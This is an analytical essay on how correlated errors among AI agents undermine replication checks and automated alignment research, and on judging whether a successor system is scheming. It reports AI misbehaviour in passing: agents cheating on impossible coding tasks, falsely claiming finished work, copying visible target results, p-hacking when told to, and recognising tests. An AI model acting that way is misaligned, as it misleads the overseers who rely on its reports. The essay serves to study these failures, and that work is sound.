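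A standard formula converts correlated checks into an equivalent number of independent ones. If each of *n* checks has an error with variance *σ*², and any two errors have an average correlation of *r*, the variance of their mean is *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*. The mean of *m* independent checks has a variance of *σ*² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives:

effective number of checks = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

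For 100 agents with a correlation of 0.3, this is 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3.3. However many agents the company adds, the number never exceeds 1 ÷ *r*:

| Agents | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The same agents can have a different *r* for each source of error. If 100 copies each train the chatbot with a new seed, the errors caused by the seeds are uncorrelated, and the average will be very precise. If they all use the same faulty script, *r* is 1 for the error it causes, and averaging 100 results reduces that error no more than running one copy would.

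Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli marked them against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%.

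Even an estimate based on the effective number can understate how often every model is wrong. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models a set of hard mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the share implied by the correlations between pairs of models. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, but it is a good reason not to rely on an average correlation to show how often all the models will fail together.

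### How much different models help

Using models from different companies reduces *r*, but not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

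Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each with models of similar ability from other developers. They built on a measure that allows for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the observed figure is 91%, it covers half the gap between 82% and 100%, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. A replicating agent might likewise be too quick to accept work that resembles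 its own.

These models are old, but newer results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. More encouragingly, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for their diversity with equally capable groups. On each of the ten benchmarks, the diverse groups gave between 0.2 and 4.3 fewer wrong majority answers per 100 questions.

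Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why diversity often disappoints. If two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of all false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share that both accept is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In tests on 15 models, the correlation between two models' acceptance of false claims was 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 across families. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each model's error rate to 5% reduces it to 2.0%. A company choosing a second model should therefore give more weight to its accuracy than to its maker. In the tests, switching to a different family made no consistent difference to how often both models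 accepted the same false claim.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors when nobody knows the right answer. The supervisor asks two models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both models accept the claim and its opposite, they share at least one error. For example, she could ask two reviewing agents whether the chatbot's gain depends on the line that checks the answer, and later whether the gain is independent of that line. If both agents say yes each time, they haven't understood the result. The test misses any error that the models make consistently, so passing it proves little.

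Nearly all this evidence comes from models answering questions. Agents that run experiments also get external measurements, which should correct some of their shared beliefs, but they can still share a bad idea about what to measure. None of these studies estimated *r* for whole replications, so the 0.3 in the example is an illustration.

### Many analysts, one dataset

Reanalysis is the check that depends most on the analyst's choices. In one study, 29 teams of human researchers used the same data on football referees to test whether players with darker skin got more red cards. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they did, and nine didn't.

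Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a much larger version with AI agents. They used the referee data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American survey data on television news and political views. For each dataset, they fixed the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but let the agents decide how to clean the data, what to adjust for and which statistical model to use.

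Four language models did the work under five sets of instructions. One set was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible, one described it as plausible, one told the agent to look for analyses that supported it, and one openly encouraged p-hacking. An AI auditor read the full records of all 4,946 runs and passed 67%.

Agents with identical data reached opposite conclusions. On the television question, the direction of the effect differed even among analyses that passed the audit. Agents given the strongest encouragement to find support were also more likely to declare the hypothesis supported than agents given the most sceptical instructions, by 34 percentage points on the television data and 66 on the programming data.

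Most of that shift came from telling agents to search for support. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, so a supervisor who lets slip what she expects probably does less harm than one who asks for a particular answer. The audit rejected 57% of runs under the strongest encouragement and 23% under neutral instructions, which reduced the difference in results between the instructions but didn't eliminate it.

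Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own runs and between 26% and 48% of the runs by each of the other three. It may have been the best analyst, but it would also have rejected fewer of its own runs if, as auditor, it missed the kinds of errors it made as an analyst. A second auditor from another developer would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

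A company could use this method honestly by publishing the results of all its runs, along with the exact instructions, so that readers could see how far the answer depends on choices that nobody can fully justify. It could also stop as soon as one agent gave the answer it wanted. If 40% of neutral runs support a claim, five runs have a 92% chance of producing at least one that does (1 − 0.6⁵). Running more agents makes both honest and selective reporting easier, so the supervisor needs a count of the runs from the system's log.

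Agents can also test how much gaps in a method's description affect the result. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study and let them fill in whatever it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own figure, so the unstated choices hardly affected that result. If the estimates had scattered, the description would have needed more detail.

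In early trials, some agents skipped the referee data and recalled the published findings from their training. They would have appeared to replicate the famous result whatever the data contained. A replication is therefore stronger evidence when the agent can't already know the answer.

### Tests with answers that only people hold

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a way to test agents on real research questions whose answers they can't already know or look up. In a "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the central question of a paper that hasn't been published yet. The researchers who wrote the paper then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

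The study used the research questions from two papers. The first was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when data in tables has changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question and $3,000 to spend on running the model, with separate funds for experiments. The graders gave the papers it wrote 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

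The agent did the engineering without much trouble, and the graders thought its early ideas resembled their own. But it abandoned those ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. On the table problem, it rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then spent the remaining days writing up the conclusion that no such detector was possible. One grader called that inference "a huge leap". Rerunning the agent's script would have confirmed every number in the paper, but it would not have revealed that the main conclusion didn't follow from them.

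A company that didn't know the answer could easily have believed the paper and dropped a good line of research. The AI reviewers would have given the company some warning. The agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the graders' objections. However, it listed the most serious ones among minor complaints and mostly returned a "Weak Reject", while the human experts were much harsher. Both papers were poor, so the study can't show whether the reviewer recognises good work or rejects everything.

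The researchers repeated the table problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent system. The model made nearly all the same mistakes, though it did find real data to work with. This suggests that a second company's model may not catch what the first one missed.

Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that would succeed 78% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing twice in a row. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Both models have successors that may well do better.

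If an agent does badly on a test of questions that people have already answered, the company has little reason to trust it on harder questions that nobody has answered. A good result is weaker evidence that the company can trust it on those questions, since they may still be open because they need something the test didn't cover.

The company can still run a version of the test that takes less work on the agents that do its replications. It could give them a mix of new results and ones it has already checked thoroughly, including a few that turned out to be false, without telling them which are which. The false ones matter most, because an agent that confirms everything would get every true result right. To be 95% confident that an agent's verdicts are wrong less than 10% of the time, the company would need 29 correct verdicts in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

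### Buying independence cheaply

For the chatbot, the company could start by having one agent rerun the original code once. If the agent can't get the same number from the same files, the company should find out why before it pays for anything else.

It could then give the problem to three agents built on accurate models from different developers, working in separate workspaces with no shared forum. Each agent would receive:

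- the purpose of the research, which is a chatbot that keeps right answers and still accepts valid corrections
- a written description of the arithmetic problems and the training
- the untrained chatbot
- a hundred of the untrained chatbot's replies, which people have marked by hand

The agents wouldn't see the original code, questions, scoring script or log, or the score of 70%. They would write their own questions and scripts. An agent that knows the test's purpose has a reason to include some users who are right, and the original test had none.

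Hiding the score matters because agents take shortcuts. When early versions of the agents that Kohler and colleagues tested could see the published results, they often copied them. Even an honest agent that knows the target is 70% may stop looking for bugs once its own score reaches it. But agents need something to check their work against. In RECLAIM, successful agents that had to rebuild a method first compared the rebuilt part with a number in the paper, and the agents' most common mistake was making no such comparison. The hand-marked replies let agents check their work without revealing the result. If they include a few replies like "Sydney and not Canberra", a script that misreads such replies should fail on them.

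Each agent might train five copies of the chatbot on arithmetic and five on recipes, to see whether the arithmetic matters. At forty minutes a run, the three agents would need 20 processor-hours altogether. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, the difference between two averages of five has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is small enough to detect the original gain of 7 points over recipes. If the true gain were only 3 points, each agent would miss it about a third of the time, so the company would need more seeds before it treated a failure to replicate as evidence against the method.

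Three agents with a correlation of 0.3 count as 1.9 independent checks, or 2.5 if separate questions and scripts reduce the correlation to 0.1. A hundred agents with a correlation of 0.3 would count as 3.3, but they would need 667 processor-hours to run the same experiments. Nobody has measured how far this design reduces the correlation, but it does rule out mistakes that come from copying the same file.

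The company should decide beforehand what will count as agreement, and report every attempt. It shouldn't settle disagreements simply by majority vote. Suppose two agents find a gain of about 7 points and the third finds none. The supervisor can run all three scoring scripts on the same replies and read the replies they score differently. She may find that the third agent made a mistake, or that only its script detected when the chatbot gave in.

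## From many results to a judgement that an AI system is safe

If three independent agents all find that arithmetic problems help the chatbot keep its right answers, the company can have reasonable confidence in that claim. Deciding whether a whole AI system is safe is much harder. Suppose the company has built a far more capable successor that can read customers' email and move their money, and the company's agents have produced several hundred studies of it. Somebody has to combine those studies into a single judgement about how the successor will behave once people use it.

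Automated alignment research is the hardest case for a supervisor because she can't safely try the system out to see whether the judgement was right. The company could retrain the old chatbot when it gave in too often, but a system with access to people's bank accounts could do serious harm before anyone noticed a mistake.

### Why researchers measure stand-ins

Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between direct tests and safe ones. Giving a new drug to patients is the most direct way to learn whether it works, but the drug may kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish harms nobody, but the results may not predict its effect in a person.

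Research on making AI more capable has some fairly direct and fairly safe tests. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can let it trade with pretend money, then with real money. Trading with real money is riskier and more informative, but the developer can usually survive a loss and try again. Griffin doubts that alignment research has anything comparable for very powerful systems, where the most direct test would be to release one and see whether it caused a catastrophe.

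Researchers therefore measure stand-ins, such as answers to questions about honesty, behaviour in invented scenarios, or signals inside the network. Somebody then has to judge how relevant the stand-in is. If the successor refuses 500 fake requests to send money to a stranger, that is good evidence about how it handles similar requests. It is much less clear how it would respond to a fraudster who exchanges emails with it for three weeks.

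The contrast is weaker for current models, because millions of people use them and developers learn from their failures. How far those lessons apply to the next system depends on how much it differs from the last one. Griffin identifies this as one of the underlying disagreements.

### How honest research could mislead

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe. The paper considers a plan in which people and AI agents work together to study the next generation of agents, with the agents doing a growing share of the work. If the evidence looks good enough, the developer releases that generation, which then helps to study the one after it.

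At each step, the plan needs an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimated risk has to be low, and the estimates have to be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred systems with an estimated risk of 1% would be scheming. Small errors matter because the plan depends on a chain of assessments. If each has a 95% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, there is only about a 60% chance that the first ten are all right.

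The argument doesn't assume that the agents doing the research are deceptive. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that scheming agents sabotage the work. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next system, since people would then at least know that they had failed. They are worried about research that nobody has sabotaged but that is convincing and wrong. Their argument has four main premises:

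1. A safety assessment requires fuzzy judgements, especially about how relevant each stand-in is and how to combine results that may share errors.
2. Human judgement on these questions is systematically flawed, so reviewers will miss some errors, and agents trained on human feedback will make errors that reviewers miss.
3. Errors in AI-made research will be harder to spot than errors in human research.
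4. Some errors may not come to light until the developer has released the system, when it may be too late to correct them.

The need for fuzzy judgement is the best supported of these. As long as researchers measure stand-ins for the real system, somebody has to judge what the measurements mean for that system, and no benchmark can replace that judgement.

The evidence that human judgement is systematically flawed is more mixed. Bowkis and colleagues point to the nineteenth-century physicists who believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. It took Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 to change their minds. In alignment research, the evidence mostly shows that experts disagree, not that they all make the same mistake. The paper doesn't measure how often safety researchers make the same mistakes.

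AI agents make serious errors on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and, in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. But people caught these errors, so the figures don't show that reviewers miss them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are easy to catch, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

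They give five reasons why AI-made errors will be harder to spot than human ones, and the support for these varies a lot:

| Reason | How it would hide errors | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training rewards work that reviewers approve, so the remaining errors are the ones reviewers tend to miss | A plausible consequence of training on approval, but nobody has measured its size here |
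| Alien mistakes | An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what the test is for | An illustration, with no comparison of human and AI error rates |
| Correlated research | Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so many studies can contain the same error | Good evidence from models answering questions, little from whole research projects |
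| Volume | Reviewers have less time for each result, and more results can depend on one another in ways nobody notices | Agents already produce more than people can read, but the effect on safety assessments is an expectation |
| Arguments people can't follow | A solution might depend on concepts that people don't have | An expectation, since Wen and colleagues could still understand all their agents' ideas |

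Optimisation pressure is expected to produce errors that suit human blind spots. These can also be alien mistakes, meaning errors unlike human ones, because few reviewers would look for a mistake that no human would make. For example, a reviewer is unlikely to check a file name.

The last premise, that errors may surface too late, is an expectation about systems that don't exist yet. In most sciences, people eventually discover a false result when they try to build on it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because the first clear sign of an overoptimistic assessment might be a catastrophe.

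The argument makes a good case that this kind of failure could happen, but it doesn't establish how likely it is. In practice, it implies that developers need agents that get these judgements right the first time. They can't train such agents on human approval alone if that approval is unreliable.

### Ten sound studies and one doubtful assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if none of its evidence is. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. They give no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how large the effect of sharing a theory can be.

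Suppose the supervisor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the company's successor is unsafe. Ten studies test it in different ways. A safe system would pass all of them, and an unsafe one would have a 50% chance of passing each. The successor passes all ten. If the studies are independent, an unsafe system would do this with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. By Bayes' rule, the remaining risk is:

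(1/1,024) ÷ (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.1%

However, all ten studies assume that the successor behaves in tests as it would with real customers. The supervisor thinks there is a 10% chance that this is false. The successor might recognise tests, or the test conversations might just be too short to bring out the problem. Suppose that an unsafe successor would then pass every test. Its chance of passing all ten is 0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1, or about 0.101, and the remaining risk is:

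0.101 ÷ (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9.2%

That is more than ninety times the first figure, although no study contains a mistake and each may have stated its assumption clearly. More studies of the same kind hardly help:

| Studies passed | Risk if the studies are independent | Risk if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

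The perfect record should also raise the supervisor's doubt about the assumption from 10% to about 18%, because she would see ten passes out of ten if the tests couldn't detect the problem.

Testing the assumption itself is far more useful. Suppose an eleventh study tested it and would, on its own, have reduced her doubt from 10% to 1%. The remaining risk would fall to about 1.1%. Running ninety more studies like the first ten instead would reduce the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point.

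Developers can study this assumption. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) reports that Anthropic found training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. After the company removed the data, the final model was much less aware of tests and also behaved better. Anthropic also used signals inside the network to estimate the effect of this awareness. Leike concludes that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement in Anthropic's models, but doesn't claim to know whether the same is true of other companies' models.

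Trusting every AI-made study a bit less would only delay the supervisor's overconfidence. Suppose she assumes that an unsafe system would pass each study two-thirds of the time, not half. Ten passes would lower her estimate of the risk to 1.7%, which is still far too low, and twenty would lower it to 0.03%. She would also lose some of the information in studies that don't share the problem.

She would do better to list what each study assumes and look for assumptions that recur. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how the probability of each claim depends on others, as one way to do this. But comparing studies two at a time can miss some links. If someone tosses two coins and writes down whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third. Studies can be related in the same way, and the average correlation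 in the formula for the effective number of checks can miss this too.

Links between studies can also change suddenly. Before 2008, banks used data from years of mostly rising house prices to estimate how often mortgages would default together. When prices fell across the United States, the estimates all failed at once. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which a new agent learns to manipulate its own training. Every study that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

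*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how different safety methods can fail for the same reasons. One method it covers uses an AI evaluator to judge another model's answers during training. This has worked even when both models came from the same starting model. But if that starting model had a blind spot about fraud, training might not remove it and the evaluator might not notice, so two apparent safeguards would fail together.

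The company could try to avoid all this by basing its assessment on a few key studies. But deciding which studies matter is another fuzzy task, and if an agent does it, the company has to trust the agent's judgement.

### Checking the work and checking the worker

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. For example, someone can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by working through its claims, or by asking who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it.

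Most people judge a story both by whether it holds together and by how hard it would be to invent. A detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few people could make up one that good. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence, because that suspect could more easily have invented it.

The company's supervisor can check an output by reading the chatbot's replies or rebuilding a method. She can check the process by reading an agent's log or testing the agent on results she already knows to be false. As outputs become harder to check, she has to rely more on what she knows about the agent.

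Researchers can train an agent on easy problems, then test it on harder ones that people can still check. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on problems too hard for people to check. Carlsmith adds that tools for reading a model's reasoning or motives would help, even if they could only rule out certain kinds of deception.

Bowkis and colleagues have a good objection to relying on this. Nobody can directly confirm that an agent's good performance carries over in the last step, from problems that people can check to those they can't. If the company trusts the agent's fuzzy judgements because it did well on easier tasks, every study that uses those judgements depends on the same assumption.

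Carlsmith also divides research into three kinds, according to how people evaluate it. For some research, they only need to check whether a number has improved. In ordinary science, they can ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and predicts new results. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to think and argue. He is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental parts of alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. But he accepts that a safety case, the argument that a system is safe to use, is at least partly conceptual. He therefore largely agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about where the difficulty lies.

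His main reply is that agents can use the experimental work to improve how people judge the conceptual work. Much of this would be research on scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people evaluate work that they couldn't evaluate alone. He suggests several experiments where the researchers know the right answer:

- Two AI systems debate a question, one defending the true answer and the other a false one, in front of a judge who doesn't know which is which.
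- Researchers keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reproduce them.
- Researchers plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI help lets those people find them.

Agents could run and score many experiments like these. Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar ones, using tasks that experts can judge easily but other people can't. This is a strong reason to think that research on fuzzy judgement can make progress.

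A company that must decide soon has less reason to be reassured. Leike reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of the year. Existing methods also tend to split a question into parts and assume that the answers are easy to combine. In a safety assessment, the answers are probabilities that depend on one another, so a debate that settles each part correctly could still produce the wrong overall estimate.

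Some of the disagreement is about the goal. Carlsmith wants to develop agents that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and then have them work on the harder problems. Leike has a similar goal and points out that alignment researchers should be able to follow such an agent's work, since it is in their own field. Bowkis and colleagues worry about arguments that people can't follow, but these are more likely to come later.

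### When a benchmark makes the decision

Chen and colleagues reply directly to Bowkis and colleagues. They argue that automation is comparatively safe for failures such as deception and jailbreaks, because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a method works.

This is a good answer for individual scores, and the August results suggest that agents can reduce failures that people already know how to measure. But people still chose the benchmarks, which can't detect failures that nobody thought to measure. For jailbreaks, they picked three ways to disguise a harmful request: adding specially designed text, asking the model to play a role, and rewording the request. Somebody has to judge whether these represent the disguises that real users will try, and whether the ten failures in the study include the ones that matter most for a new system.

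Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the Bowkis paper, had worked on this problem earlier with Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* credits the three of them with a scale of four levels of automation:

| Level | Who writes the safety method | How people check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People, with AI filling in details | They make sure that the details can't make the method unsafe |
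| 2 | AI | They run tests on the systems it produces |
| 3 | AI | They run tests and also check the reasoning behind the method |
| 4 | AI | They trust the AI to know when it is right |

Irving, Korbak and Hilton argue that level 2 is a form of level 1. Suppose the company lets its agent train the successor in any way and accepts any version that scores 99% on the safety tests. The agent, its workspace and the tests together make up one safety method, which people designed. That method works only if an unsafe successor couldn't score 99%, and the company still has to justify that claim itself. The company therefore needs to examine this arrangement as carefully as a training method written by its own staff.

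The justification also has to cover how hard the agent searches. A test that would catch nearly every unsafe system in ten attempts might miss one that an agent finds after 10,000. If the company relies on limiting the number of attempts, it has to explain why the limit is low enough.

The company can still test AI-written methods, which may save a great deal of time, but the savings come mostly from the search. People still have to explain why passing the tests would make the system safe.

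Level 3 would let agents contribute to that explanation, but people would then have to check it, which can be hard even for a single experiment. Suppose an agent reports that it made the successor misbehave with a harmless-looking request. If the agent found that request by searching through thousands of rewordings, the result may not reflect what customers will encounter. The supervisor has to understand the search to judge how much the result matters.

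The three researchers also recommend asking whether a less automated method would be enough. For example, instead of using an agent that is free to design its own experiments, the company might be able to train one model to rewrite conversations until the successor misbehaves. This narrower method would be easier to analyse, and it might work with a weaker model that is less dangerous in itself.

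### Dividing the work between people and agents

Wen and colleagues, who include Leike, expect human effort to move from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. Costs also favour this shift. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, about 37 times the roughly $4 an hour it cost to run each agent. At those prices, a failed search wastes little money, but a bad metric wastes much more because every later search will optimise the wrong thing.

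The supervisor should therefore spend much of her time on what the agents measure. She might test the successor's resistance to fraud with short requests, long email threads and forged documents, so that no single trick improves every score. She also needs at least one test that isn't used to make any choices. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to decide which leading methods to test further, so they kept the auditing tool Petri as the untouched test for those methods.

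Agents may soon propose metrics as well. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in such a metric would affect all the research that relies on it. The supervisor can test a proposed metric first. For example, she could have people train one copy of the successor to help fraudsters and another to resist them, then check whether the metric distinguishes between them. She would have good reason to reject a metric that fails this test, though one that passes might still miss subtler problems.

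It is less clear how much people should direct the search. Wen and colleagues found that nine agents made faster progress and reached a higher score when each started with a different vague direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on the same few approaches. A list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance worked much worse. But Chen and colleagues found that giving five agents different ideas from human researchers didn't help. The tasks differed, so both findings may be right. Either way, a supervisor who is short of time can probably leave the choice of method to the agents.

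She also has to decide how much evidence a claim needs, and the positions above suggest different answers. For the claim that a training method reduces a known failure, Chen and colleagues' approach of using several benchmarks and then a fresh test is reasonable. Following Carlsmith, she could accept somewhat weaker evidence about an output if she had strong evidence about the agent that produced it. Bowkis and colleagues would also want evidence that whoever combines the results does so well. They suggest, among other things, testing agents on forecasts of related events, where treating the events as independent would lead to measurable errors.

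The standard for the whole system should cover assumptions as well as test results. Suppose the company will release the successor only if the risk that it is unsafe is below 1%. In the ten-study example, no number of passes can meet that standard until doubt about the shared assumption falls to about 1%.

Showing that failures are rare takes a lot of evidence, even when the tests are realistic. If a system has no failures in *n* independent, representative trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show with this confidence that the successor makes an improper payment in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 representative conversations with no improper payments. It could simulate these conversations, but would then have to justify assuming that simulated customers behave like real ones.

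At some point, the supervisor should stop collecting scores and try to understand the ones she has. One sign that she has reached this point is that further studies no longer reduce the main doubt, as happened after about ten studies in the example. Another is that benchmark scores keep rising while the results of an independent audit stop improving. She should also stop if nobody on her staff can explain in their own words why a method is supposed to make the system safe.

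Leike suggests that agents could replicate their most interesting results many times to gain confidence in them. This would help guard against chance results, but not against a mistaken assumption that every replication shares. When a commenter raised the problem of correlated errors, Leike replied that he expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would give them a chance to correct such errors. His expectation is plausible while people can follow the work. But he also warns that once models do things people don't understand, alignment research would feel more like hill-climbing on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

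Before the research begins, the supervisor should write down her reasons for stopping. By the time one of them applies, she may have several hundred favourable results and a launch date, and she will be tempted to decide that the reason no longer matters.
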